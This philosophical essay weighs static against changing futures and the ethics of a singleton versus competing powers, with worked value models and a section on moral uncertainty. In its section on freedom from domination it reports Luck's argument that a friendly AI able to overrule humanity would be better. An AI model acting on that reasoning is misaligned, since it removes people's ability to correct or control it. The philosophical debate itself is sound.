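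## Whether a good future is finished or keeps changing

A universe can contain many ways of life at once or one after another. The second possibility raises the question of whether a civilization that reached a very good state should stay there. Some thinkers hold that a good future eventually reaches a state where it stops changing in any important respect, while others hold that it should keep changing for as long as it lasts. A singleton with every value fixed seems to suit the first ideal, and a competitive world whose values evolve seems to suit the second, but both fit less well than they appear to.

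### Plato's case for staying put

Plato gives the classic argument for a finished state in the second book of *The Republic*, when he asks whether gods ever change their shape. He argues that any change must come from outside a thing or from the thing itself. Food and weather have the least effect on the healthiest bodies, and well-made furniture lasts longest, so outside forces should have no effect on a perfect being. Such a being would not change itself either, since it "can only change for the worse" and nobody wants to become worse.

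The same two steps can be applied to a civilization. A civilization with no rivals and good forecasts would have little to fear from outside. It would also have to want no change from within. Plato has the founders of his ideal city work towards this by censoring the stories that nurses tell, because what children learn first is hard to alter later. But in the eighth book he concedes that even this city will decay, because its rulers will one day miscalculate the right times for having children, and the next generation of rulers will be worse. An AI that enforced a constitution and restored itself from exact copies would remove this particular weakness.

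The argument can also be made without gods. If a state is the best possible, every other state is at most as good, so leaving it can't be an improvement. This is true almost by definition, but it allows for ties. If a thousand states were equally good, a civilization could move among them forever and lose nothing. The argument also depends on judging a civilization at a single instant, and some goods take time. Holding a symphony's best chord for an hour wouldn't improve the symphony. If the best thing a civilization can have is like a symphony in this way, the best future has to contain change.

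### Objections to static utopias

In a Tanner Lecture, the philosopher Leszek Kolakowski proposes reserving the word "utopia" for beliefs in a final condition where "there is nothing to correct any more". Berlin had earlier observed in a 1978 lecture, *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West*, that most utopias are static, because people whose wishes are all satisfied have no reason to change anything.

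Isaiah Berlin thought no real society could be finished. He believed that great goods conflict, so every arrangement sacrifices some of them and someone will always have a reason to want a different one. He also thought that each solution creates new needs. Children take for granted what their parents fought for, and then want something else. This is a good prediction about human beings, but a singleton could design citizens who never wanted anything else. Berlin would have hated such a society, but his prediction would be wrong about it.

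Some utopians never aimed at perfection. Lyman Tower Sargent complains in *In Defense of Utopia* (2006) that people describe utopias as perfect, and argues that nearly all utopias criticize the present by imagining something better. H. G. Wells wrote in *A Modern Utopia* (1905) that a modern utopia should be "kinetic", a hopeful stage in a long series of improvements. His utopia was also a single world state, so the idea of combining one highest authority with continual change is more than a century old.

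### Brentano's principle and the shape of a life

Berlin's objections are mostly about what people are like, but Brentano, from whom Chisholm took his principle about variety, thought that one kind of change is good in itself. If two processes contain exactly the same goods and evils, but one goes from bad to good and the other from good to bad, Brentano held that the first is better. He called this the *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. In his book on Brentano's theory of value, Chisholm (1986) discusses such ideas partly because they bear on the problem of evil, since a bad beginning might belong to a better whole.

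David Velleman defends a similar judgment about individual lives in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He compares a life that begins with a deprived childhood and ends with success and a peaceful retirement to one that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He thinks most people would consider the first life better, even if every moment in it had an equally good or bad counterpart in the second. If they are right, the value of a life isn't just the sum of the value of its moments.

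Velleman argues that an event gets part of its value from its place in a person's story, and that goods don't count for more simply because they come late. A politician who could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties might not care which, but he would care a great deal whether they came at the end of a long climb or just before a collapse. Winning an election after years of effort rewards the effort, while winning the lottery makes it pointless, even if both would make him equally happy. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may be wasted if they end in divorce, but they can become the foundation of later happiness if the couple work things out.

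Other philosophers are less sure that the shape of a life matters. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) compare an academic who is famous for many years with one who struggles for decades and becomes a star only near retirement. They think it far from obvious that the second has the better life, and add that nearly all professional athletes become famous early. In *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, Stephen Campbell criticizes an argument that the shape of a life can be good for us without being good at any particular time. If people enjoy seeing their lives improve, that enjoyment is already included when we add up their well-being over time.

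The preference for better endings may also come partly from how people remember experiences. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 men put one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they had the same minute followed by 30 seconds in which the water became slightly warmer but still hurt. When the men chose which trial to repeat, about two-thirds picked the longer one, even though it involved more pain. This result is a reason not to trust the preference without further argument, although cold water is a poor model of a whole life.

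### Two histories with the same total

Unlike a life, a history has different people living through its early and late parts. Suppose a history has five ages of equal length and population, each with a number for its average welfare.

| History | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Level | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Falling | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
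| Level, with a worse start | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 27 |

Brentano's principle directly compares only the rising and falling histories, which have the same contents in reverse order. But someone who thinks improvement is good in itself will probably also prefer the rising history to the level one. They must then accept that people in the first age get 2 instead of 6, because a rising history with the same total as a level one has to start below it.

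When a life gets better over time, the person who suffered early on enjoys the rewards, but when history gets better over many generations, the people who suffered early on are dead before the rewards come. Kant found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building in which only the last would live. This difference would shrink if people lived for millions of years, since the same people could see both the bad start and the good end.

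In *The Shape of History*, Masny raises a more serious problem for the view that a rise is good in itself. We can turn the level history into a rising one just by making early lives worse, as in the last row of the table. This benefits nobody, yet on this view it makes the history better in one respect. Masny also doubts that Velleman's account extends from lives to histories. Learning from our own misfortune may redeem it, but the lessons that people today have drawn from centuries of discrimination don't cancel the harm to those who suffered it.

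Masny still thinks that an improving history is usually better than a declining one. He imagines two worlds, each equal for half of its history and unequal for the other half. In one, a lucky discovery of resources gradually makes people equal. In the other, people begin as equals and lose their equality through neglect. The second seems worse, and Masny thinks this is because its people failed to preserve something valuable. His view develops Cohen's idea that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist. On this view, such failures are bad in themselves, but improvement as such adds no value.

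This account explains some of the appeal of change. Masny quotes Samuel Scheffler's view that a culture survives only by changing, since people keep it alive by reinterpreting and adding to it. The campaign against malaria would likewise suffer if it never tried new treatments. A level history may therefore be a sign that people have neglected their projects. But this reasoning applies only while there are improvements left to make. Once a civilization has cured every disease and learned nearly everything useful, its medicine could stay the same for a billion years without anyone neglecting it.

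Masny's account also bears on how fast a civilization should use its resources. He imagines a resource, Compound X, that greatly improves life but will eventually run out. If the order of good and bad periods made no difference, people could use most of it at once and let later generations decline. Masny thinks they should use it gradually, so that their descendants can sustain the institutions and traditions they inherit. The reachable stars are like Compound X, because they will all eventually burn out. On his view, the shape of a decline is bad if people caused it by squandering the stars early, but not if nobody could have prevented it.

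### Change without a direction

Arguments for improvement don't support change without direction. A history that goes 6, 8, 4, 6, 6 also totals 30, but its rises and falls cancel out and it ends where it began. Masny makes a related point with a world, borrowed from Johann Frick, in which each generation dies out before the next is born, as mayflies do. If storms and earthquakes happen to become rarer over time, later generations have better lives, but Masny thinks this history is no better than the same one in reverse.

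Competition could produce a history that keeps changing but only repeats itself. In Kerr's experiment with three strains of bacteria, each strain could displace one rival and be displaced by the other. If three kinds of civilization were related in the same way, every takeover would look like progress to the winners, but after three takeovers the original kind would be dominant again.

Random change is also more likely to harm a good civilization than a bad one. If most possible futures are worth about 0.1, a random change will usually help a civilization at 0.02 and nearly always harm one at 0.9. This is the sound part of Plato's argument, and it holds even if the good civilization isn't perfect.

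Blind experiments can still lead to improvement if people can undo the ones that fail. Suppose each experiment is equally likely to raise value by 1 or lower it by 1. A civilization that keeps every result gains nothing on average, while one that reverses the failures gains an average of 0.5 per experiment, minus whatever harm the failures do before they are reversed. This requires someone who can tell which experiments failed and has the power to reverse them. Competition also filters results, but it keeps the ones that help their holders win, whether or not they raise value.

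### Would endless life be boring?

A civilization with nothing left to correct might still need change to keep its members interested. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this problem for individuals in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), using the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir that has kept her 42 years old for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

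Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened. What he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. Other desires, such as wanting a comfortable bed, matter only if one is going to be alive anyway. A person whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of categorical desires. She could avoid this by becoming someone with quite different interests, but then it's unclear why she should look forward to that person's life as her own.

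The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures don't wear out. People may tire of a puzzle once they have solved it, but they go back to good food, music, sex or prayer if they leave enough time in between. Elina is also an odd test case because she is the only immortal among people who die, and she has to keep changing her name. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, in which people with certain unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

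That bet might be safer for a digital mind, which could run a copy of itself for a million years and see whether the copy was still happy. It could also edit out its own boredom, although Williams would ask how much of the original person was left. A civilization could also counter boredom by having children, since even the oldest music is new to a child. But if nobody ever died, the growing population would need more and more resources.

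### Do interesting things run out?

In his "fun theory" essays of 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky asks whether there is enough worthwhile activity to fill a very long future. In *Complex Novelty*, he points out that learning is fun but uses up fun, since nobody can have the same insight twice. Fast learners face this problem sooner because they notice that a hundred different puzzles are really the same one. His solution is for minds to grow. Humans exceed chimpanzees far more in the kinds of insight they can enjoy than in brain size. If this pattern continues, each increase in intelligence makes available far more new challenges than anyone could use up before the next.

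Bostrom is less confident in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world" where technology can meet every practical need. Even studying and exercise lose their usual point, because machines can give people knowledge or fitness directly. He distinguishes boredom, a feeling, from boringness, a property of the activity itself. Such a civilization could abolish boredom by adjusting people's brains. But someone like the person John Rawls imagined, whose greatest pleasure is counting blades of grass, might spend a century enthralled and still have a boring life.

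Bostrom suspects that the deepest kinds of novelty come early. Babies learn that objects continue to exist when out of sight and that other people have minds, and adults rarely discover anything as important. Similarly, a civilization can discover evolution only once. After the great discoveries, there may be endless small ones, such as the exact history of each of a trillion asteroids. He doesn't conclude that life in a solved world would be bad, because people could still have pleasure, beautiful experiences, absorbing activities, goals they set themselves and traditions that only they could carry on.

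Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagree partly about whether larger minds would keep finding deep things to learn. Mathematics gives Yudkowsky's side some support because it has an endless series of problems that no single method can solve, but that doesn't guarantee that the millionth problem will be as interesting as the tenth. Even if new discoveries ran out, every new child could make the old ones again. That would be enough if each person's life should contain discoveries, but not if history as a whole should keep including new ones.

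### The physical limit on novelty

Physics limits novelty of either kind. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. A region that holds b bits has 2ᵇ distinguishable states, so it must eventually either stop changing or return to an earlier state. For something with the size and mass of a human brain, b is at most about 2.6 × 10⁴².

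There are too many states for any mind ever to go through them all. A brain that changed state 10⁴³ times a second for 10¹⁰⁰ years would pass through only about 10¹⁵⁰ states, a negligible fraction of the total. By comparison, the last ordinary stars will probably burn out within about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) years. But nearly all of the possible states are meaningless noise, so the number of interesting ones could be much smaller, and nobody knows how to count them.

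Memory may be a tighter limit. A mind that could store 10¹⁵ bytes and added a million bytes of memories each day would be full after about 2.7 million years, and would then have to grow or forget. Forgetting would make old pleasures new again, though Williams might wonder whether someone who had forgotten her first million years was still the same person. Growing would postpone the problem, but it would take more resources.

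If continual improvement depended on resources, a civilization would have to stop improving long before it ran out of new things to create, such as music. Improving by 1% every million years is extremely slow by human standards. But if each improvement required 1% more resources, a civilization that began with one star would be using all 10²² reachable stars after about 5 billion years. To keep improving until the last stars burned out, it would have to improve about 20,000 times more slowly.

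Rival powers and singletons are subject to the same physics, so these limits don't favour one over the other. The limits may not make a future much worse either. A novel can be good even though it ends, and someone who thinks each life should contain novelty has no reason to mind if a similar life was lived a billion years earlier.

### Which futures suit which ideal

The number of powers doesn't settle which ideal a future fits, because laws, customs and individual lives can change at different speeds.

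| Future | What stays the same | What changes | Nearest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton with every value fixed | Laws, aims and approved ways of life | Very little of importance | Plato's, if the values are right |
| Singleton with a few fixed rules | The basic laws | Art, science, customs and most of morality | Wells's |
| Competitive world that is still developing | The pressure to grow | The leading powers and their values | Wells's, but only if the winners tend to be better |
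| Competitive world in equilibrium | The practices that compete best | Very little of importance | Neither, unless those practices happen to be good |

A singleton with a few fixed rules can satisfy much of both ideals. Its basic laws would protect what Plato wanted to protect, and people could keep writing, exploring and arguing under them. It would satisfy someone who wants moral progress only if the basic laws were right or people could still correct them. A fully fixed singleton needs nearly all its values to be right, because Plato's argument applies only to a civilization that has already reached a very good state.

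A competitive world may keep changing without getting better, and it may eventually stop changing. If technology stopped advancing and the most competitive practices took over everywhere, as Assadi suggests they might, the world would be as static as any utopia Berlin criticized, even though nobody would have chosen it.

A singleton can also choose its pace. It could save stars for later ages or spread its discoveries over a billion years, while a power with rivals would usually fall behind if it tried. But slowing down would be questionable if it meant keeping a cure from people who needed it so that their descendants could enjoy steadier progress.

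## What the main ethical theories say

Two people can agree about how much a race to colonise space would waste and how likely a singleton is to go wrong, and still disagree about which future is better, because their ethical theories value different things. Most of these theories favour a singleton if certain facts hold and competition if they don't. Nobody yet knows some of the most important facts, such as whether minds that evolved to compete would be happy.

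### Easygoing and fussy views

How much the choice matters depends on how hard a theory is to satisfy. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future. They classify moral views by how likely such a future would be if humanity survived but nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if that chance is very low, perhaps less than 1%, and more easygoing the higher the chance.

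An easygoing person might care only that people are free, prosperous and able to live as they choose. Either a tolerant singleton or a peaceful balance of powers could provide that, so the main task is to avoid tyranny, war and extinction. A fussy person should expect nearly every future that nobody aimed for to fall far short. That includes Assadi's evolutionary future, which Forethought thinks could fall short even if nearly everyone had the same moral view. A singleton can aim for a particular future, but a fussy person should expect most singletons to choose the wrong one.

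Fussy moral views seem to be common. An environmentalist sees the present world destroying species, a socialist sees extreme inequality, and an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year. Each thinks a different fault has deprived the world of much of its potential value. Greater wealth might remove some of these faults and make others worse.

### Value as a product of factors

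Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, which multiplies several factors together, shows how one fault could do so much damage:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. One might measure how well a civilization treats digital minds, another whether it has the right idea of wellbeing, and another how it uses space. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78, but its value is the product of those scores, about 0.02. In the original example, five independent factors give an expected value of (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

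A single authority might get all the factors right or wrong together, because the same judgment lies behind every decision. Forethought works out the extreme case, in which all five factors always have the same score. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the expected value rises to 1/6 (about 0.17) because high scores now multiply other high scores. A single ruler could therefore judge every question somewhat worse and still produce a higher expected value, as long as the average score on each factor stayed above about 0.36.

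However, this advantage comes from having one decider for each place, so many powers could have it too. For example, a thousand powers could each rule their own territory and decide all five factors there.

| Who decides | Expected value | Chance that the whole future is mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| One authority whose five scores are always equal | 0.17 | 13% |
| One authority whose five scores are independent | 0.03 | Less than 0.1% |
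| A thousand powers, each with five equal scores | 0.17 | Almost none |
| A thousand powers, each with five independent scores | 0.03 | Almost none |

On a linear view, the number of powers doesn't affect the expected value here. A world with many powers does worse than one with a consistent ruler if the powers divide the factors among themselves, for example if one bloc decides how everyone treats digital minds and another decides who may settle space. The powers could do much better if they learned from one another. If ten powers had independent scores and all adopted the best approach to each factor, the expected value would be about 0.62. But they would have to recognize the best approach and want to copy it. If competition instead spread whatever grew fastest, and growth was unrelated to value, the expected value would be 0.03 again.

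The assumption that one ruler's scores rise and fall together is also doubtful, since a ruler can be wise about war and completely wrong about which machines can suffer. MacAskill finds the argument for a single decider intriguing, but warns that centralized power has a terrible record and that the argument needs more study before anyone acts on it. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since no factor can fall below 0.

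### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, anywhere. Their view is linear, so they want nearly all the reachable galaxies put to use, and they also care a great deal about how those galaxies are used. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best use of a given amount of matter and energy would produce far more value than almost any other. They mention a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Ratings of remembered experiences are rough evidence even about humans, but the experiences of minds designed for joy might vary even more in intensity.

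Suppose a singleton has a probability p of choosing the best use and otherwise produces almost nothing of value. Suppose competition wastes a share w of all resources, and that the rest produces an average welfare h, where the best use would produce 1. The total utilitarian should then prefer the singleton if:

p > (1 − w) × h

If races waste 20% of resources and competitive minds are a tenth as happy as possible for the resources they use, the singleton needs more than an 8% chance of choosing well to be the better future. If those minds feel nothing, any chance is enough. If they suffer on balance, even a singleton that left the stars empty would be better. Trade could also raise the value of a competitive future.

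Some philosophers also add up lives, but first subtract a critical level from each person's welfare. Compare a trillion workers with a welfare of 1 each to a billion people with a welfare of 100 each. The workers' total welfare is ten times as high. But if the critical level is 2, each worker lowers the value of the world by 1, and the smaller population is much better. The difference matters because unlimited copying of minds could push incomes down to subsistence. A total utilitarian could welcome a huge population of barely happy minds, while a critical-level theorist would want an authority to limit copying.

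Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a more basic problem. Utilitarians usually rank risky options by expected value, but some probability distributions have no expected value. In a Cauchy distribution, for example, extreme results are so common that the average of a growing sample never converges. Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution like this for humanity's future. If so, total utilitarians can't rank any real options, including a singleton and competition, by expected value alone, and they need a further principle.

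### Bounded views at cosmic scale

Someone who finds such enormous stakes absurd may prefer a bounded view, but most versions turn out to be fussy too.

A limit on the value of the whole universe hardly affects humanity's choices, because humanity's share of that value is so small. The same is true if the limit applies only to humanity's contribution but is extremely high. For example, if filling every reachable galaxy would bring humanity only about 1% of the way to the limit, half the galaxies would be worth about half as much as all of them. In both cases, someone with a bounded view should choose almost exactly as someone with a linear view would.

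A low limit on humanity's own contribution does change the verdict. If the limit applies to goods and bads separately, even one star system full of misery could keep the future from being mostly great. That favours an authority that can ban cruelty everywhere, as long as its own laws don't require cruelty.

If bads are subtracted from goods first, the view can be easygoing, since a few well-run galaxies would be enough for a mostly great future. A world with many powers then has a slight advantage over a singleton, because only some of the powers need to succeed, provided the others don't do enough harm to outweigh them. But the view has odd results. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great.

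Views that limit how good a future can be, but not how bad, can also make extinction attractive. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore regard easygoing bounded views as a narrow and rather implausible group, although many people would probably find what these views imply about the common-sense utopia more natural than what linear views imply.

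### Suffering-focused views

People with suffering-focused views think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and some think it is all that matters. MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things such as happiness. At ten times the weight, a future would be worse than extinction if a tenth of its resources supported suffering and the rest supported equally intense happiness.

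People with these views fear the worst singleton because a cruel ruler, or one who wanted endless punishment for wrongdoers, could spread suffering to every star, and nobody could intervene. They also fear unending competition. If pain made workers more productive, selection would spread it, and any employer who stopped using it would be outcompeted. Rivals might also torture minds to carry out threats.

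Dividing power doesn't by itself reduce expected suffering, just as it doesn't raise the expected share of resources controlled by good people. The comparison therefore depends on whether the struggle for absolute power favours cruel people more than competition favours cruel methods.

Someone who mainly fears suffering could reasonably want a limited authority that bans torture and threats everywhere, or a binding compromise among the powers. Tomasik describes cases in which people who want to reduce suffering would gain more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. Some would prefer that nobody settle space at all. Only a singleton, or an equally effective agreement, could guarantee that, because a single power that broke the ban could eventually settle the stars by itself.

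### Perfectionist and objective-list views

On an objective-list view, things such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and beauty make a life good apart from the pleasure they bring. Perfectionists similarly value developing and using a being's highest abilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of "happiness machines", minds in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, might call this future nearly perfect, while an objective-list theorist might think it lacked almost everything of value. A singleton that locked in the wrong one of these two theories could lose nearly all the value the universe could have held, even if its inhabitants felt wonderful or led rich and admirable lives.

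Competition would probably preserve some of the goods on the list. Almost anyone with a long-term aim needs knowledge and engineering, so powers that cared only about growth would still produce plenty of both. But Forethought points out that people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. Someone who reads in order to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Goods that don't help anyone compete, perhaps including play and some kinds of beauty, could disappear.

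The size of the loss depends on whether the values of the goods on the list add or multiply. Suppose there are five equally important goods, and competition fully preserves three and destroys two. If their values add, the future is worth 0.6 of the maximum, which most singletons would struggle to match. If they multiply, it is worth nothing, and only an authority that deliberately protected all five goods could do well. A perfectionist who cares mainly about the greatest achievements might still favour competition if rivalry drove a few minds to discoveries that a comfortable civilization would never attempt. Someone who includes autonomy on the list will also rate a singleton lower if it designs its citizens' values, even if it provides everything else.

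### Egalitarian views

Egalitarians care about how welfare, resources or power are divided as well as about the total. Unlimited competition is hard to reconcile with this, since even small differences in growth rates can eventually leave one group with nearly everything. Giving space to whoever claims it first could make such gaps permanent.

A singleton could give everyone equal shares, but equality alone doesn't make its future good. A world where everyone has a welfare of 5 is more equal than one where half have 6 and half have 10, but everyone is worse off. Most egalitarians therefore count total welfare too, or give extra weight to the worst off. They must also decide whether inequality matters between galaxies that never have contact.

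Digital minds make the question of power especially difficult. If humans own them, the inequality may be unjust even if the digital minds enjoy their work. If each one gets a vote, they will soon outnumber human voters and control nearly everything. An egalitarian who counts minds equally should accept that result, but someone who thinks human values have special importance might see it as a disaster. An egalitarian may also object to a ruler whom nobody can question, even if everyone gets an equal share, because the ruler still has all the power.

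### Freedom from domination

Philosophers in the republican tradition object to unchecked power itself. Pettit says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, and he argued that even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. After the colonists win independence, their new government passes more laws and interferes with them more than the empire did. Republicans still consider them freer, because they control their government. A machine singleton that its inhabitants hardly notice resembles the empire, and on this view they aren't free if it could interfere more whenever it chose.

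*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) applies this to a superintelligence that cares about people, and compares humans under it to the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people it affects can challenge it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, and that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow doubts that designers could make it incapable of wanting to harm anyone, and adds that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

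Whether every singleton dominates depends on what "arbitrary" means. Some republicans think power is not arbitrary if rules known to everyone reliably control it. A machine that could only enforce a published constitution might pass this test. Others require that the people affected control the power themselves. A constitution that nobody can change fails this second test, while a world government that answers to its voters could pass it.

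Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that some domination may be worth accepting. In his example, technology corrupts humanity, which decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI that can never act against humanity's interests fails to prevent the slaughter, but one that can overrule humanity stops it. Luck thinks the future with the second AI is clearly better and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being overruled for the right reasons. He compares the AI's power to that of parents over children, though he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have it.

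The example shows that other values can outweigh freedom from domination, but not that people under the AI are free. The AI in the example is also right by stipulation, whereas people under a real singleton would have to decide whether to trust its judgment without knowing that it is right.

Republican political theorists shouldn't automatically prefer competition, since independent powers can also be tyrants. Those who want to minimize domination overall might prefer one authority that governs lightly to many tyrants. But those who think nobody may dominate others, even to reduce domination elsewhere, must reject the singleton whatever it prevents.

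### How an authority came to rule

Rights and consent raise a separate question, because an authority can gain power wrongly and still govern well. Suppose one world government began with a conquest a million years ago, but its citizens can now vote it out. Another began with everyone's free consent, but nobody can now remove it. Only the second dominates its citizens, despite its better origin. Even if we know a government's origin and whether it dominates its citizens, we don't yet know how valuable life is under it.

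This distinction matters when reading older objections to world government. Kant warned that it would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* attributes to Pauline Kleingeld the view that Kant objected only to creating a world state by force. It replies that a violent beginning doesn't by itself make a state despotic, since Kant accepted that civil society usually began with violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes another objection, that the harm done in creating a world government might outweigh its benefits. A utilitarian can accept that argument, but a rights theorist could condemn a conquest even if it left no lasting harm.

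A scale from extinction to the best feasible future measures only the outcome. MacAskill deliberately leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. Someone could therefore rate a singleton at 0.9 and still think it would be wrong to impose it on people who refused. Their descendants might be glad it existed, but that wouldn't mean the people who refused had consented. The descendants' approval would count for even less if the singleton had designed them to give it.

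These objections also apply to competitive futures. Powers that seize territory, enslave digital minds or break agreements violate rights, and a peaceful balance among the winners doesn't make their conquests legitimate.

| Theory | Facts that decide the verdict | Future it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The ruler's chance of choosing the best use of resources, the happiness of competitive minds, and waste | Competition if its minds are happy enough to outweigh the waste and the ruler's chance of choosing well; otherwise a singleton |
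| Critical-level views | Whether typical competitive lives are above the critical level | A singleton that limits copying, unless most competitive lives are clearly above the level |
| Bounded views that are linear in practice | The same facts as for linear views | The same future as the matching linear view |
| Bounded views with a low limit, bads subtracted first | The risk of extinction or very large harms | Whichever is safer, with a slight preference for many powers |
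| Bounded views with a low limit, bads counted separately | Whether anyone creates even a star system's worth of misery | A singleton that bans cruelty, if its own laws are sound |
| Suffering-focused views | Whether absolute power or competition creates more suffering, and who can stop threats | A limited authority or binding compromise; otherwise whichever future contains less suffering |
| Perfectionist and objective-list views | Which goods help their holders compete, and whether goods add or multiply | Competition if most goods survive and they add; a singleton that protects every good if they multiply |
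| Egalitarian views | How unequal growth becomes, and whether unequal power counts in itself | A singleton that shares fairly and answers to everyone, or many powers that limit inequality |
| Freedom from domination | Whether people can challenge and remove those who rule them | Neither an unaccountable singleton nor a world of local tyrants |
| Rights and consent | How rulers gained power and how they treat people | Whichever arises and continues without violating rights |

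## Choosing when unsure which theory is right

A person can understand all these theories and know all the relevant facts, but still be unsure which theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. The choice between a singleton and competition then depends partly on how much credence, or confidence, the person gives each theory. In the earlier example, where each decider has a 10% chance of having good values, a singleton is worth 0.10 on both the linear and the square-root view. Many powers that waste half of everything are worth 0.05 on the linear view and 0.22 on the square-root view.

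Suppose someone gives the linear view a credence of 60% and the square-root view 40%.

### Following the favourite theory

The simplest rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, so this person would choose the singleton. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the result depends on how we count theories. Suppose the person realizes that their linear view was two theories, one that adds up pleasure and one that adds up fulfilled desires, and gives each 30%. The square-root view is now the most likely single theory, so the rule recommends many powers, even though the person is just as confident as before that value is linear.

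We can fix this by adding up the credence in the theories that favour each option. Both linear theories favour the singleton, so it has a 60% probability of being the right choice. However, this still ignores how much we would lose by choosing wrongly. Choosing many powers loses 0.05 if the linear view is right, while choosing the singleton loses 0.12 if the square-root view is right.

### Weighing credence and stakes together

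MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it on a given theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence. If only outcomes matter, the values above can serve as choiceworthiness. With a credence of p in the linear view:

Singleton = 0.10

Many powers = 0.05p + 0.22(1 − p)

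At 60%, many powers score 0.118 and come out ahead. The singleton wins only if credence in the linear view is above about 71%.

Their main argument for this rule is that we already handle uncertainty about facts this way. They imagine Sophie, who is sure it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether she lacks facts about chickens' minds or moral knowledge about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

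The 71% threshold depends on how much competition wastes. If many powers wasted only 10% of resources, they would score 0.09 on the linear view and 0.30 on the square-root view, and the singleton would be the better choice only if credence in the linear view were above about 95%. At 90% waste, the two futures tie on the square-root view, so the singleton would be the better choice at any credence in the linear view above zero.

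### Comparing stakes across theories

The calculation also assumes that a value of 1 means the same on both views. Each theory determines the relative sizes of its own differences in value, but not how large they are compared with another theory's. If we multiplied every linear value by ten, the linear view would still rank all gambles the same way, but it would count for ten times as much in the average.

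One way to choose the multiplier is to find something that might have the same value under both theories. The original calculation assumes this is true of using all the universe's resources well. It might instead be true of using a small first portion, with the theories differing on how much the rest adds. If the first hundredth of the resources is worth 0.1 on the linear view, as it is on the square-root view, then all the resources together are worth 10 on the linear view.

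| What the theories value equally | Multiplier for linear values | Credence in the linear view needed to favour the singleton |
|---|---|---|
| All resources | 1 | About 71% |
| The first hundredth | 10 | About 20% |
| The first ten-thousandth | 100 | About 2% |
| The first millionth | 1,000 | About 0.2% |

Neither theory determines which row to use. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same difficulty in comparing humans with animals. Someone who stops believing that humans matter 10,000 times as much as animals might conclude that animals matter far more than they thought, which makes eating meat a grave risk, or that humans matter far less, which makes it a minor one. MacAskill and colleagues treat these as separate theories and think people should use ordinary moral argument to decide how much credence to give each.

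If there is no fact about how two theories' values compare, MacAskill and colleagues suggest normalizing the theories, which means rescaling their values so that equally credible theories have equal influence. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the difference in value between the best and worst options the same for every theory. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread across all the options. With only two options, both methods make the stakes equal, so the threshold moves from 71% to 50%.

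But the threshold then depends on which options we include. If we add extinction and the best feasible future, worth 0 and 1 on both views, either method puts the threshold back at just over 70%. Someone with a credence of 60% would switch from the singleton to many powers because of two options that nobody can choose. We could avoid this by normalizing over every conceivable option, but nobody knows how to calculate that. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options.

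Fixing extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 has its own problem, according to *No Easy Eutopia*. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If value is scaled this way, anyone choosing between small, familiar options should have responded by giving unbounded views less than a billionth of their previous weight, which seems absurd.

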